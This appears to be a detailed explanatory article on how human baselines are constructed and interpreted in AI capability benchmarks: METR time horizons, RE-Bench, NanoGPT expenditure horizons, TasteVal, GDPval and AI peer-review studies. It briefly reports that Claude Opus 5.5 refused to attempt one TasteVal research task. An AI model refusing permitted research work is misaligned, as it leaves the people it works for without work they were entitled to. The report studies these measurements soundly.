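| Leave out publicly available tasks | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon 40% shorter |

Oddly, fitting a logistic curve can give a model a shorter 50% time horizon when it does better on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. A logistic curve can fit such failures only by being flatter, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all the failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

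### Contractors, maintainers and pay

The largest dispute about the human times concerns experience with the code. METR gave some issues from its own repository to contractors and to the staff who maintain it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Witkin concludes that METR's baselines, and so the models' horizons, are badly inflated. If the gap between contractors and maintainers were the same across the whole suite, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time.

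METR accepts part of this. On its method page, it says that the human times probably overestimate how long experts take in their normal jobs, and it recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge. The AI agent also starts without that knowledge, so someone new to the work is the fairer comparison for measuring ability. An employer who already has an experienced maintainer needs to compare the agent with that maintainer instead.

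However, the factor of 5 to 18 doesn't apply directly to HCAST. METR wrote the HCAST tasks to be self-contained, whereas knowing a working repository helps people resolve its issues. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts, which suggest a smaller gap that varies with task length. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of the time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port.

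Witkin also criticises METR for paying baseliners by the hour when it wanted to measure their speed. The strength of this objection depends on the bonuses. For example, a baseliner paid $80 an hour for a task that takes four hours on average earns an extra $160 for succeeding and another $320 for finishing first. Spending one more hour on the task brings in $80 but puts the $320 at risk, so it pays only if it lowers the baseliner's chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. This gives baseliners with a good chance of winning a reason to hurry, but Witkin's objection does apply to those who expect to be slower than the others, because they have no financial reason to hurry. A fixed fee for each success would avoid the problem, but it would also encourage people to give up early on hard tasks.

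Witkin argues that a small group recruited from the METR staff's own network cannot represent "humans". It clearly cannot, but a random sample of adults would fail most of these tasks and provide no times for them. It is more useful to ask which software professionals the sample resembles. Kwa thinks that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Whether typical engineers would be faster or slower is unknown, but METR could find out by paying a second, independently recruited group to repeat some of the tasks.

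### The baseliners' own horizon

Other critics argue that METR underestimates AI models. METR's records include the baseliners' failures, so one can fit the same kind of curve to people. That curve crosses 50% at about an hour and a half, meaning that the professionals who supplied the times failed about half their attempts at tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon on the original suite was longer, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

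The human curve is flatter than GPT-5's, so people did better on the longest tasks. The two curves cross at about four and a half hours. Some critics would instead report this crossing point, as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people, because they see no reason to require 50% success from an AI on tasks that most professionals fail.

However, this calculation gives an extremely unstable result. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is almost parallel to the human one, and the two cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If properly motivated people would succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% that the human curve implies, the crossing point drops to 36 minutes. Since METR's baseliners could give up, faced a time limit and often failed for incidental reasons, their success rate is a poor measure of what people can do. The argument does establish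 that a 50% horizon is not a threshold for human-level ability, because a capable engineer would have a finite horizon too.

### What errors do to the trend

METR puts more weight on the growth of the time horizon than on any model's exact figure. On its original task suite, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Defenders of the chart often say that the growth rate is still right if all the human times are wrong by the same factor. Witkin replies that the errors are not all of the same kind.

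Let t be the time that an ideal group of baseliners would take, and suppose that METR's reported time is c·t^a. If the true horizon doubles every D months, then after x months it is

H(x) = H₀ · 2^(x/D).

The reported horizon is then

c · H(x)^a = c · H₀^a · 2^(ax/D),

which doubles every D/a months. The constant c multiplies every horizon and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The exponent a divides it. With a true doubling time of seven months, an a of 1.25 would make it appear to be 5.6 months, and an a of 0.8 would make it appear to be 8.75.

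A constant error still affects forecasts of when a model will reach a given horizon. If all the human times are five times too long, the true horizon is log₂ 5, or about 2.3, doublings behind the reported one. At seven months per doubling, models reach each milestone about 16 months later than the chart implies.

Some of the known problems lower *a* and others raise it. Time spent reading instructions adds proportionately more to short tasks, which lowers *a*. Dropping failed attempts also lowers it, because this shortens the measured times most for the hardest tasks. Exaggerated time estimates for long tasks raise *a*. Witkin emphasises that specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners but could not do one-minute tasks much faster, which would also raise it.

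Kwa argues that because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, even an error that grows with length would change the long-run doubling time only slightly. Suppose the longest times are three times too long and the shortest are right. The true range is then a factor of 3,333, and the true doubling time is about 1.14 times the reported one. A reported seven months is really about eight, which supports Kwa's defence of the long-run trend. The same error has a larger effect over a shorter range. The time horizons of GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) differ by a factor of only 91. If the upper end of that range were three times too long and the lower end right, the true doubling time would be 1.32 times the reported one, so the 131 days that METR reported for models released since 2023 would really be about 173. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the related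 warning that errors in the times for long tasks, which are mostly unmeasured, could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, including the one that counted failed attempts. It could not test for one potential bias, which is that stronger baseliners may have taken on the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look too short and the estimate of *a* too low.

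The choice of tasks has had a larger effect than any of these variations. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for GPT-5 went up. METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

A single exponent may also be too simple. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time baseliners spent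 on instructions may help explain the flat stretch. A model would appear to improve suddenly in this range even if its underlying ability were improving at a constant rate.

Witkin's other argument about the trend is that about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which newer models are more likely to have seen in training. When METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, most rose or fell by 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded the public RE-Bench tasks, on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones.

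The reanalyses show that a single model's horizon can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Kwa says much the same about Claude Opus 4.5. Its interval is roughly 2 to 20 hours, and he has no idea whether its true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But the reanalyses don't support Witkin's conclusion that the METR chart "cannot be saved", because an error of that size cannot account for the growth of horizons in METR's data from seconds to hours.

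### Passing tests and finishing the job

Even perfect data on human completion times would not settle what counts as success. METR's time-horizon tasks have success criteria that software can check. In August 2025, METR compared such automatic scoring with a fuller human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from its trial of experienced developers and had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

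Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the maintainers' tests and passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), roughly the rate expected from its time horizon of about an hour. METR staff then examined 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial further work. Each had at least three of five kinds of defect: wrong or missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other weaknesses in the code.

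Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the automatic tests, and none of the four was acceptable. With so few cases, the true share of acceptable submissions among those that pass could still be as high as about 53% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), so the study doesn't show that passing code is never usable. The repair times are more informative. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring a passing submission up to standard, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15 submissions. These are rough judgements by people who had not written the original code. The projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent set-up that it had not tuned much.

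The baseline is mismatched because the maintainers' 1.3 hours covered the whole job, including the documentation and tests that the projects required, while the model's automatic score covered only the core functions. HCAST avoids this mismatch by scoring baseliners and models on the same criteria, but neither group's results cover the parts of the job that software can't check.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and later ones write much better code. But METR's November 2026 results still show a gap between checkable work and work that calls for judgement. As Newsroom America reports, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

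### Using a horizon to delegate work

Kwa warns that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can be given every task that takes an employee less than 12 hours. The model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon, and its reliability rises slowly as tasks get shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. Some work needs success rates of 98% or more before it is worth automating, particularly when mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. METR's present suite can't measure reliability near that level. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

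Failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR found that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps with the mixed third. Knowing which tasks belong to which group would be more useful to a manager, but the time horizon doesn't show this.

Whether delegating a task to an AI saves time depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work. Suppose a person needs T hours for a task, spends v hours instructing the AI and checking its work, and does the task from scratch if the AI has failed. Trying the AI first takes v + (1 − p)T hours on average, where p is the AI's chance of success, so delegation saves time when v is less than pT. For a four-hour task with a 50% chance of success, instructing and checking must take under two hours. If the checker misses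 some failures, the time lost to them has to be added to the average. The METR study of August 2025 gives a case where the person repairs the AI's work instead of starting again. With 42 minutes of repairs on tasks that took maintainers about 78 minutes, delegation would have saved time only if instructing and reviewing took less than roughly 36 minutes.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Real jobs also require people to consult colleagues and work out what their employer wants, which METR's original tasks did not.

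Evidence from workplaces suggests that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work with METR-style horizons at 80% success. An extrapolation to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios are uncertain because the 26.7 hours was inferred from the models' scores on a general capability index, not measured by METR. The companies' tasks may also include some that nobody could have completed. To explain the whole difference, these problems would have to account for a factor of more than a hundred.

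Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six leading models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. An organisation can run the same kind of trial and use the horizon to help choose its first tasks. Good tasks to start with are self-contained, well below the 50% horizon for that kind of work, and easy to check.

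## Experts and AI on open-ended research tasks with equal budgets

To calculate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that an agent either passes or fails, but much of AI research has no clear finishing point. A team that has made a training program 10% faster can always look for another 1%. Scores on such open-ended tasks keep rising with effort, so an expert's score means little unless the reader knows how much effort it took. Evaluators therefore give people and AI systems the same budget and see how far each gets.

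Researchers comparing experts and AI on equal budgets first have to decide what to make equal. If both sides get the same number of hours, the AI benefits from reading and typing faster. If both get the same computing power for experiments, the AI's reasoning between experiments is not limited. If both get the same amount of money, the AI can usually make many attempts for the price of one human attempt. Which side wins can depend on this choice and on the size of the budget.

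### Two hours or 32

The best-known example is RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of AI research tasks. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the top AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts outscored the AI two to one when both had 32 hours. The ratio of expert to AI scores therefore rose eightfold between the two budgets. Part of the AI's early lead probably comes from the time experts need to read unfamiliar code before they can change it.

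The systems of 2024 are out of date, but in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR offers a general explanation for the pattern. He argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Spending on an agent therefore solves many problems cheaply and then achieves little more, while spending on people keeps producing results.

This is also why running an agent twice doesn't double its gains. In Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, much as a fruit picker can reach only the lower branches, so a second run finds little that the first one missed. In this model, each new generation of AI brings a one-time jump in progress but no lasting acceleration. If that is right, an AI's lead on a small budget is weak evidence of who would be ahead on a large one.

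### Matching money

Cunningham and three colleagues turned this idea into a measurement for METR (2026). An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human above it. If people need k dollars for each 1% of improvement, and the agent has achieved an improvement of g(x) per cent after spending x dollars, the horizon is the value of x at which

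g(x) = x / k.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two leading contestants told METR that they had worked an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together cut the time by 9.8%. From this and other estimates, METR calculated that each 1% reduction takes 16 hours of human work, which costs about $2,500. It then spent up to $10,000 on each of six AI models' attempts to improve on a record from March 2026.

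Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. Opus 4.8's final improvement was about 1.5%, whereas people would have achieved 4% for $10,000 at METR's rate. The speedrun's maintainer judged some of the agents' changes too brittle to accept. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

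The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would drop to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. METR's estimate could easily be too low. One of the two contestants reported about 500 more hours of background thinking and conversation over the year, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. METR left these hours out, and including them would roughly double the cost of a typical record.

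*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites this work as evidence that agents are approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers. For the models METR tested, that claim is fair for budgets up to a few thousand dollars but not for larger ones.

### Matching computing power

Jaffe and Sherburn's own test, TasteVal, from October 2026, holds computing power equal instead. It measures the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which they call experimental research taste. The test has eight new AI research tasks, whose details they keep secret so that models can't learn the solutions in training. They did publish one task that they had left out of the test, in which the researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on that selection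 predicts other text in each language.

The person or model taking the test describes an experiment in words instead of writing code. An AI coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, and reports the results. Nobody tells the coder whether it is working for a person or a model. A second AI system sends back descriptions that leave research decisions to the coder, and a third makes sure that the coder's reports contain no research advice. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

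The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing research in the relevant field. The experts had the same AI coder as the models but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the baseline is AI-assisted for coding and tool-assisted, without AI, for everything else.

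This arrangement separates judgement from programming, so differences in coding speed don't favour either the experts or the models. Without the shared coder, a model's lead could mean only that it had finished more experiments. In fact, the experts proposed about twice as many experiments as the best models. They typically changed one thing at a time, while at least one leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, bundled several training runs into each experiment.

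The arrangement leaves out whatever researchers learn by handling the code themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters for a model by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and its results hardly changed. Experts may be affected differently, because directing a coder in writing was probably less familiar to them. The checking system rejected between five and six of their descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with about one every two runs for Claude Opus 5.5. Rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice. The baseline also doesn't measure what these experts could do with AI help in planning.

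Equal computing power left the other resources unequal.

| Average per run, unless stated | Experts | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU budget | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Time taken (median) | 67 hours of work | 48 hours elapsed (all models) |
| Experiments proposed | 49 | 24 |
| Total cost | $9,123 | $282 |

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the experts needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the experts reach a score in 40 GPU hours and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Another measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each of the 20 models six times per task and averaged the results.

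| Model | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Performance multiplier (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24 to 1.11) | 0.84 (0.55 to 1.13) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.55) |

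Opus 5.5's result amounts to reaching in about 17 GPU hours what took the experts 40. It is the only model in the table whose interval lies wholly above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. (Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one task, but leaving that task out for everyone changed its multiplier only to 2.25.)

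The two measures differ so much because later GPU hours improve scores only slightly. If scores rise as a fixed power of computing time, and each doubling of that time raises the score by 11% or 12%, then a 2.3-fold advantage in computing time corresponds to a 14% advantage in score. It would be accurate to describe such a result as AI using GPU time more than twice as efficiently as experts, but misleading to describe it as AI being more than twice as good.

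The compute multiplier also exaggerates small differences near a tie. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the stronger run's time only until it first reached that score, but they count all 40 hours of the weaker run. If an expert and a model both make their last improvement at hour 25, the model's multiplier is 40/25, or 1.6, if it finishes slightly ahead and 25/40, or 0.63, if it finishes slightly behind. The rule has some justification, because the weaker run did use its remaining hours without improving. But a model that often wins by a small margin will get a multiplier well above 1.

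Opus 5.5's figure is also indirect. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the results into expert units using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. They did this because a direct comparison with experts doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the experts' best score.

Unlike on RE-Bench, the ranking didn't reverse as the budget grew. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results for smaller budgets, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 GPU hours onwards. They saw no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more GPU time, though they didn't test longer runs.

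Giving the model and the experts equal amounts of money would favour the model further. An expert run cost about 32 times as much as an Opus 5.5 run, mostly because of salary, at $119 an hour. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts and cost less, so it had no expenditure horizon within the budgets they observed. They believe that models could do substantially better with as much money as the experts had, but the evidence for this is thin. Making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments raised its total cost by 53% and its compute multiplier by 38%, but the confidence interval for the 38% gain includes zero. If Cunningham and Shetty are right, 32 runs of one model would mostly find the same improvements as each other.

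Opus 4.8 matched the experts' final scores on TasteVal but fell behind people on NanoGPT once the budget exceeded $3,300. TasteVal's tasks are new, so easy improvements remain, whereas NanoGPT contestants had already made most of the easy ones over nearly two years, and some recent records had come from AI. Research at a leading AI company is probably more like NanoGPT.

### The best of two or three experts

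For each task, TasteVal's expert baseline is the best human attempt, while a model's score is an average over its runs. This favours the experts, and the advantage grows with the number of human attempts. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact figures for normally distributed scores. On average, the best of two attempts exceeds the mean by 0.56 standard deviations, and the best of three by 0.85.

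Suppose that experts on some task average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, and that a model averages 115.

| Number of experts | Expected best score | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +15 |
| 2 | 111 | +4 |
| 3 | 117 | −2 |
| 6 | 125 | −10 |
| 10 | 131 | −16 |

The experts and the model are equally good in every row, but the model appears to beat the experts in the first two rows and lose to them in the rest. TasteVal had 24 expert runs across eight tasks, an average of three per task, so its baseline is well above a typical expert's performance, and Opus 5.5's reported lead understates its lead over a typical expert. If the average expert finished 10% below the best one, Opus 5.5's multiplier against the average expert would be about 4.5, under the assumption used above about scores and computing time.

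Even so, the best of three people is usually well below the best in the world. The top scorer among three people drawn at random from a population is, on average, at the 75th percentile of that population, and the top scorer among two is at the 67th. Some of the winner's advantage is also luck, which the same person might not have on a second attempt.

The rule also affects the cost comparison. The ratio of about 1/30 compares one model run with one expert run, but each task's baseline took three expert runs on average, which together cost about $27,000. An employer who wanted that level of performance would have to pay for all three attempts or know in advance whom to hire.

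Using the best attempt is still a reasonable choice. It protects the baseline from an expert who misunderstood the task or had a bad week, and a claim that AI has overtaken experts should require it to beat the strongest one available. The main drawback is that the baseline depends heavily on who took part. The best of three scores varies by about 0.75 standard deviations from one group of three to the next. TasteVal's confidence intervals don't include this variation, because Jaffe and Sherburn kept the human results fixed when they calculated them. On the same assumption as before, a best expert who scored 10% higher on every task would have cut Opus 5.5's multiplier from 2.3 to about 1.25.

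Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing every attempt. Readers can then compare the average expert with the average model run, or the best of three experts with the best of three model runs.

### From short experiments to automated research

TasteVal provides good evidence that a model can direct a series of small experiments at least as well as a strong expert who plans without AI, and for far less money. Such work is a real part of AI research. Whether the result extends to other AI research depends largely on how quickly and clearly researchers can tell that an idea has worked.

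In TasteVal, researchers can usually tell within ten minutes whether an idea works, because scoring is quick and the score they see is a reliable guide to the final one. METR points out that a company, by contrast, may not learn whether a new method for training its largest models works until it has spent millions of dollars on computing. To see how much models rely on clear feedback, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions, so it is unknown whether their results would have fallen as much. A human baseline for tasks with hidden scoring would be more informative than a larger one for the existing tasks.

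The tasks also rewarded skilful use of known methods more than invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and it found none with a wholly new component. It found none among the experts' solutions either; 72% of those combined published techniques and 20% only tuned an existing recipe. The result therefore doesn't show that models are less inventive than people, and TasteVal can't be used to judge who would do better on a problem that needs a new idea.

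Researchers also have to choose which problems to work on, but TasteVal does not test this because the problems are given. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by testing whether models can judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%. This baseline measures agreement among experts, who may agree on a proposal that later fails, whereas TasteVal scores the results of the experiments.

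These gaps matter for forecasts of when AI could automate AI research, a capability that several developers' safety thresholds cover. Compute multipliers on TasteVal have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. The performance multiplier, calculated from the same runs, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no significant acceleration. Some of the recent rise in the compute multiplier could also come from the jump it makes when models draw level with experts, since the best models overtook the experts during this period.

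## Blind grading of professional work by people and by AI

Software can score many AI research tasks by running the result, but it can't judge the quality of a legal memo or a sales forecast. To evaluate such work, researchers have a person and an AI system each produce the same deliverable. Judges who don't know which is which then pick the better one or score both. The AI's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

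In blind grading, the human baseline is the work that graders compare with the AI's. The AI's win rate can rise because the model is better or because the human work is careless, so the figure means little unless the reader knows who did the human work and under what conditions, who judged it, and how ties were counted.

### OpenAI's GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover paid work across much of the economy. The company took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges.

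Professionals from each occupation wrote requests based on their own work, attached any files needed and produced the deliverables. They had at least four years of experience, with an average of 14, and fewer than one in ten applicants were selected. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a public subset of 220, five per occupation. These take a professional 404 minutes on average. Other members of the same occupation graded the work, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

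At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. In December, Arora (2025) discussed a rate of 70.9% in *GDPVAL*, and the *GDPval* poster for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reported roughly 74% for the top model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists the latest rates, which are 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

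OpenAI has since released stronger models, but *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement, gives many benchmark results and no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and reports results in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. It put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between the two. The gap between the two models doesn't show how either would do against a professional.

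### Ties, opponents and graders

GDPval's headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The poster treats 50% as parity with the professionals, which is right only if there are no ties. If two equally good contestants tie 20% of the time, each wins 40% and so "wins or ties" 60%. In general, parity is at (1 + t) / 2, where t is the share of ties. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore probably further from parity than its 47.6% suggests. Counting ties this way matters less for GPT-5.5, which lost only 15.1% of its comparisons. If each tie counted as half a win, its score would still be above 50% as long as fewer than about 70% of all comparisons were ties.

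The human work in GDPval had some advantages over everyday work. The same person wrote the request and produced the deliverable, and so knew exactly what the request meant. Experts revised their tasks after feedback, and each task went through five human reviews on average. An employee who submits a first draft in response to someone else's request would set a lower baseline.

Patwardhan and colleagues call the professionals "unaided" when comparing their costs with those of AI, but the professionals must have used software, since the deliverables include spreadsheets and engineering designs. The baseline is best understood as tool-assisted, provided that the professionals didn't use AI. If some did, the win rate partly compares AI with people using AI, and understates the model's lead over people working without it.

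Graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a pair of graders full marks for choosing the same winner and half marks if only one of them called a tie, and agreement averaged 71%. Such disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%. If graders pick the worse deliverable 20% of the time and a model's work is better on only one task in ten, the model will win 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, of its comparisons. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the work is equally good or that the graders can't tell which is better.

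Grading by experts is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trained an AI grader. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, close to the rate at which they agreed with one another. But it did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own work. An AI grader is a poor choice for a close comparison that includes a model from the same company.

### What style gives away

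The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged, so graders may have recognised some of the AI work. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Recognition could raise or lower a model's win rate, because some graders may distrust anything that looks like AI while others are impressed by its polish. Researchers could measure this effect by asking graders to guess the source and comparing the win rates of those who guessed correctly with the rest.

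Presentation also affects the result when graders don't guess the source. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude came first. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Clients care about layout, so graders were right to reward it, but judging whether a model's calculations are reliable requires a separate measure of accuracy.

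### AI against well-paid peer reviewers

Most studies of this kind are open to the objection that the people weren't trying very hard. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to rule this out by choosing unusually good examples of human peer review, in which researchers comment on one another's unpublished papers.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who are paid well and may get more work if they do a good job. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, and former journal editors said the reviews were among the best they had seen. King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026 (124 papers and 134 reviews), so they could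 not pick reviews that suited their argument.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition it had the reviewers' instructions and no tools, and in the tuned condition it had a purpose-written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged each pair of reviews. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders and that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. This rule prevents false wins caused by a judge favouring whichever review it reads first.

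The AI review with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30. If those 30 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share favoring the AI would run from 69% to 96%. In a separate check of the matched reviews, 5.5% of the AI's claims about the papers were marked as wrong, compared with 15.9% of the human reviewers' claims.

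The editors' judgments matter more than their small number suggests, because an AI judge may simply prefer AI writing. Turner (2026) adds in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI, and that the AI kept its lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length or rewrote the human ones in an AI style. However, the editors hadn't read the papers, so they could tell which review looked more useful but not whether its criticisms were correct. King and Worthington partly addressed this with the check on errors and by giving GPT-5.5 the full papers, which left the AI ahead in at least 132 pairs.

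Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects other objections: that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that the editors may not have known the papers' fields, and that an AI had generated the criteria for judging. The first two limit how far the result generalizes. The third seems weaker because, according to Dolan, the seven criteria were rapidPeer's own and the AI only decided which of them applied to each paper. The overall verdict was also a separate judgment from those criteria. Erz also finds a win rate of almost 100% suspicious in itself, but a win rate measures how consistently one side is better, not by how much. If one reviewer always finds one more real problem than the other, a good judge will prefer that reviewer every time.

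### What strong opponents add

If AI reviews are more useful to authors than the best human reviews, they should also be more useful than those of a tired, unpaid referee. A study that used ordinary referees instead of strong reviewers could not show that AI reviews are more useful than the best human ones.

This works only for the quality on which the reviewers were strong. RapidPeer asks reviewers to help authors improve a paper and tells them not to dwell on whether it suits a particular journal, so the comparison gives no evidence about a referee's other job, advising an editor on what to publish. King and Worthington also did not measure whether papers got better after their authors read the AI's comments.

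The argument also doesn't carry over to other AI systems. Dolan mentions a 2026 study of 119 papers at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which ordinary human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews above human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models, papers and measures, so one AI system can outperform excellent reviewers in one study while another does worse than ordinary reviewers elsewhere.

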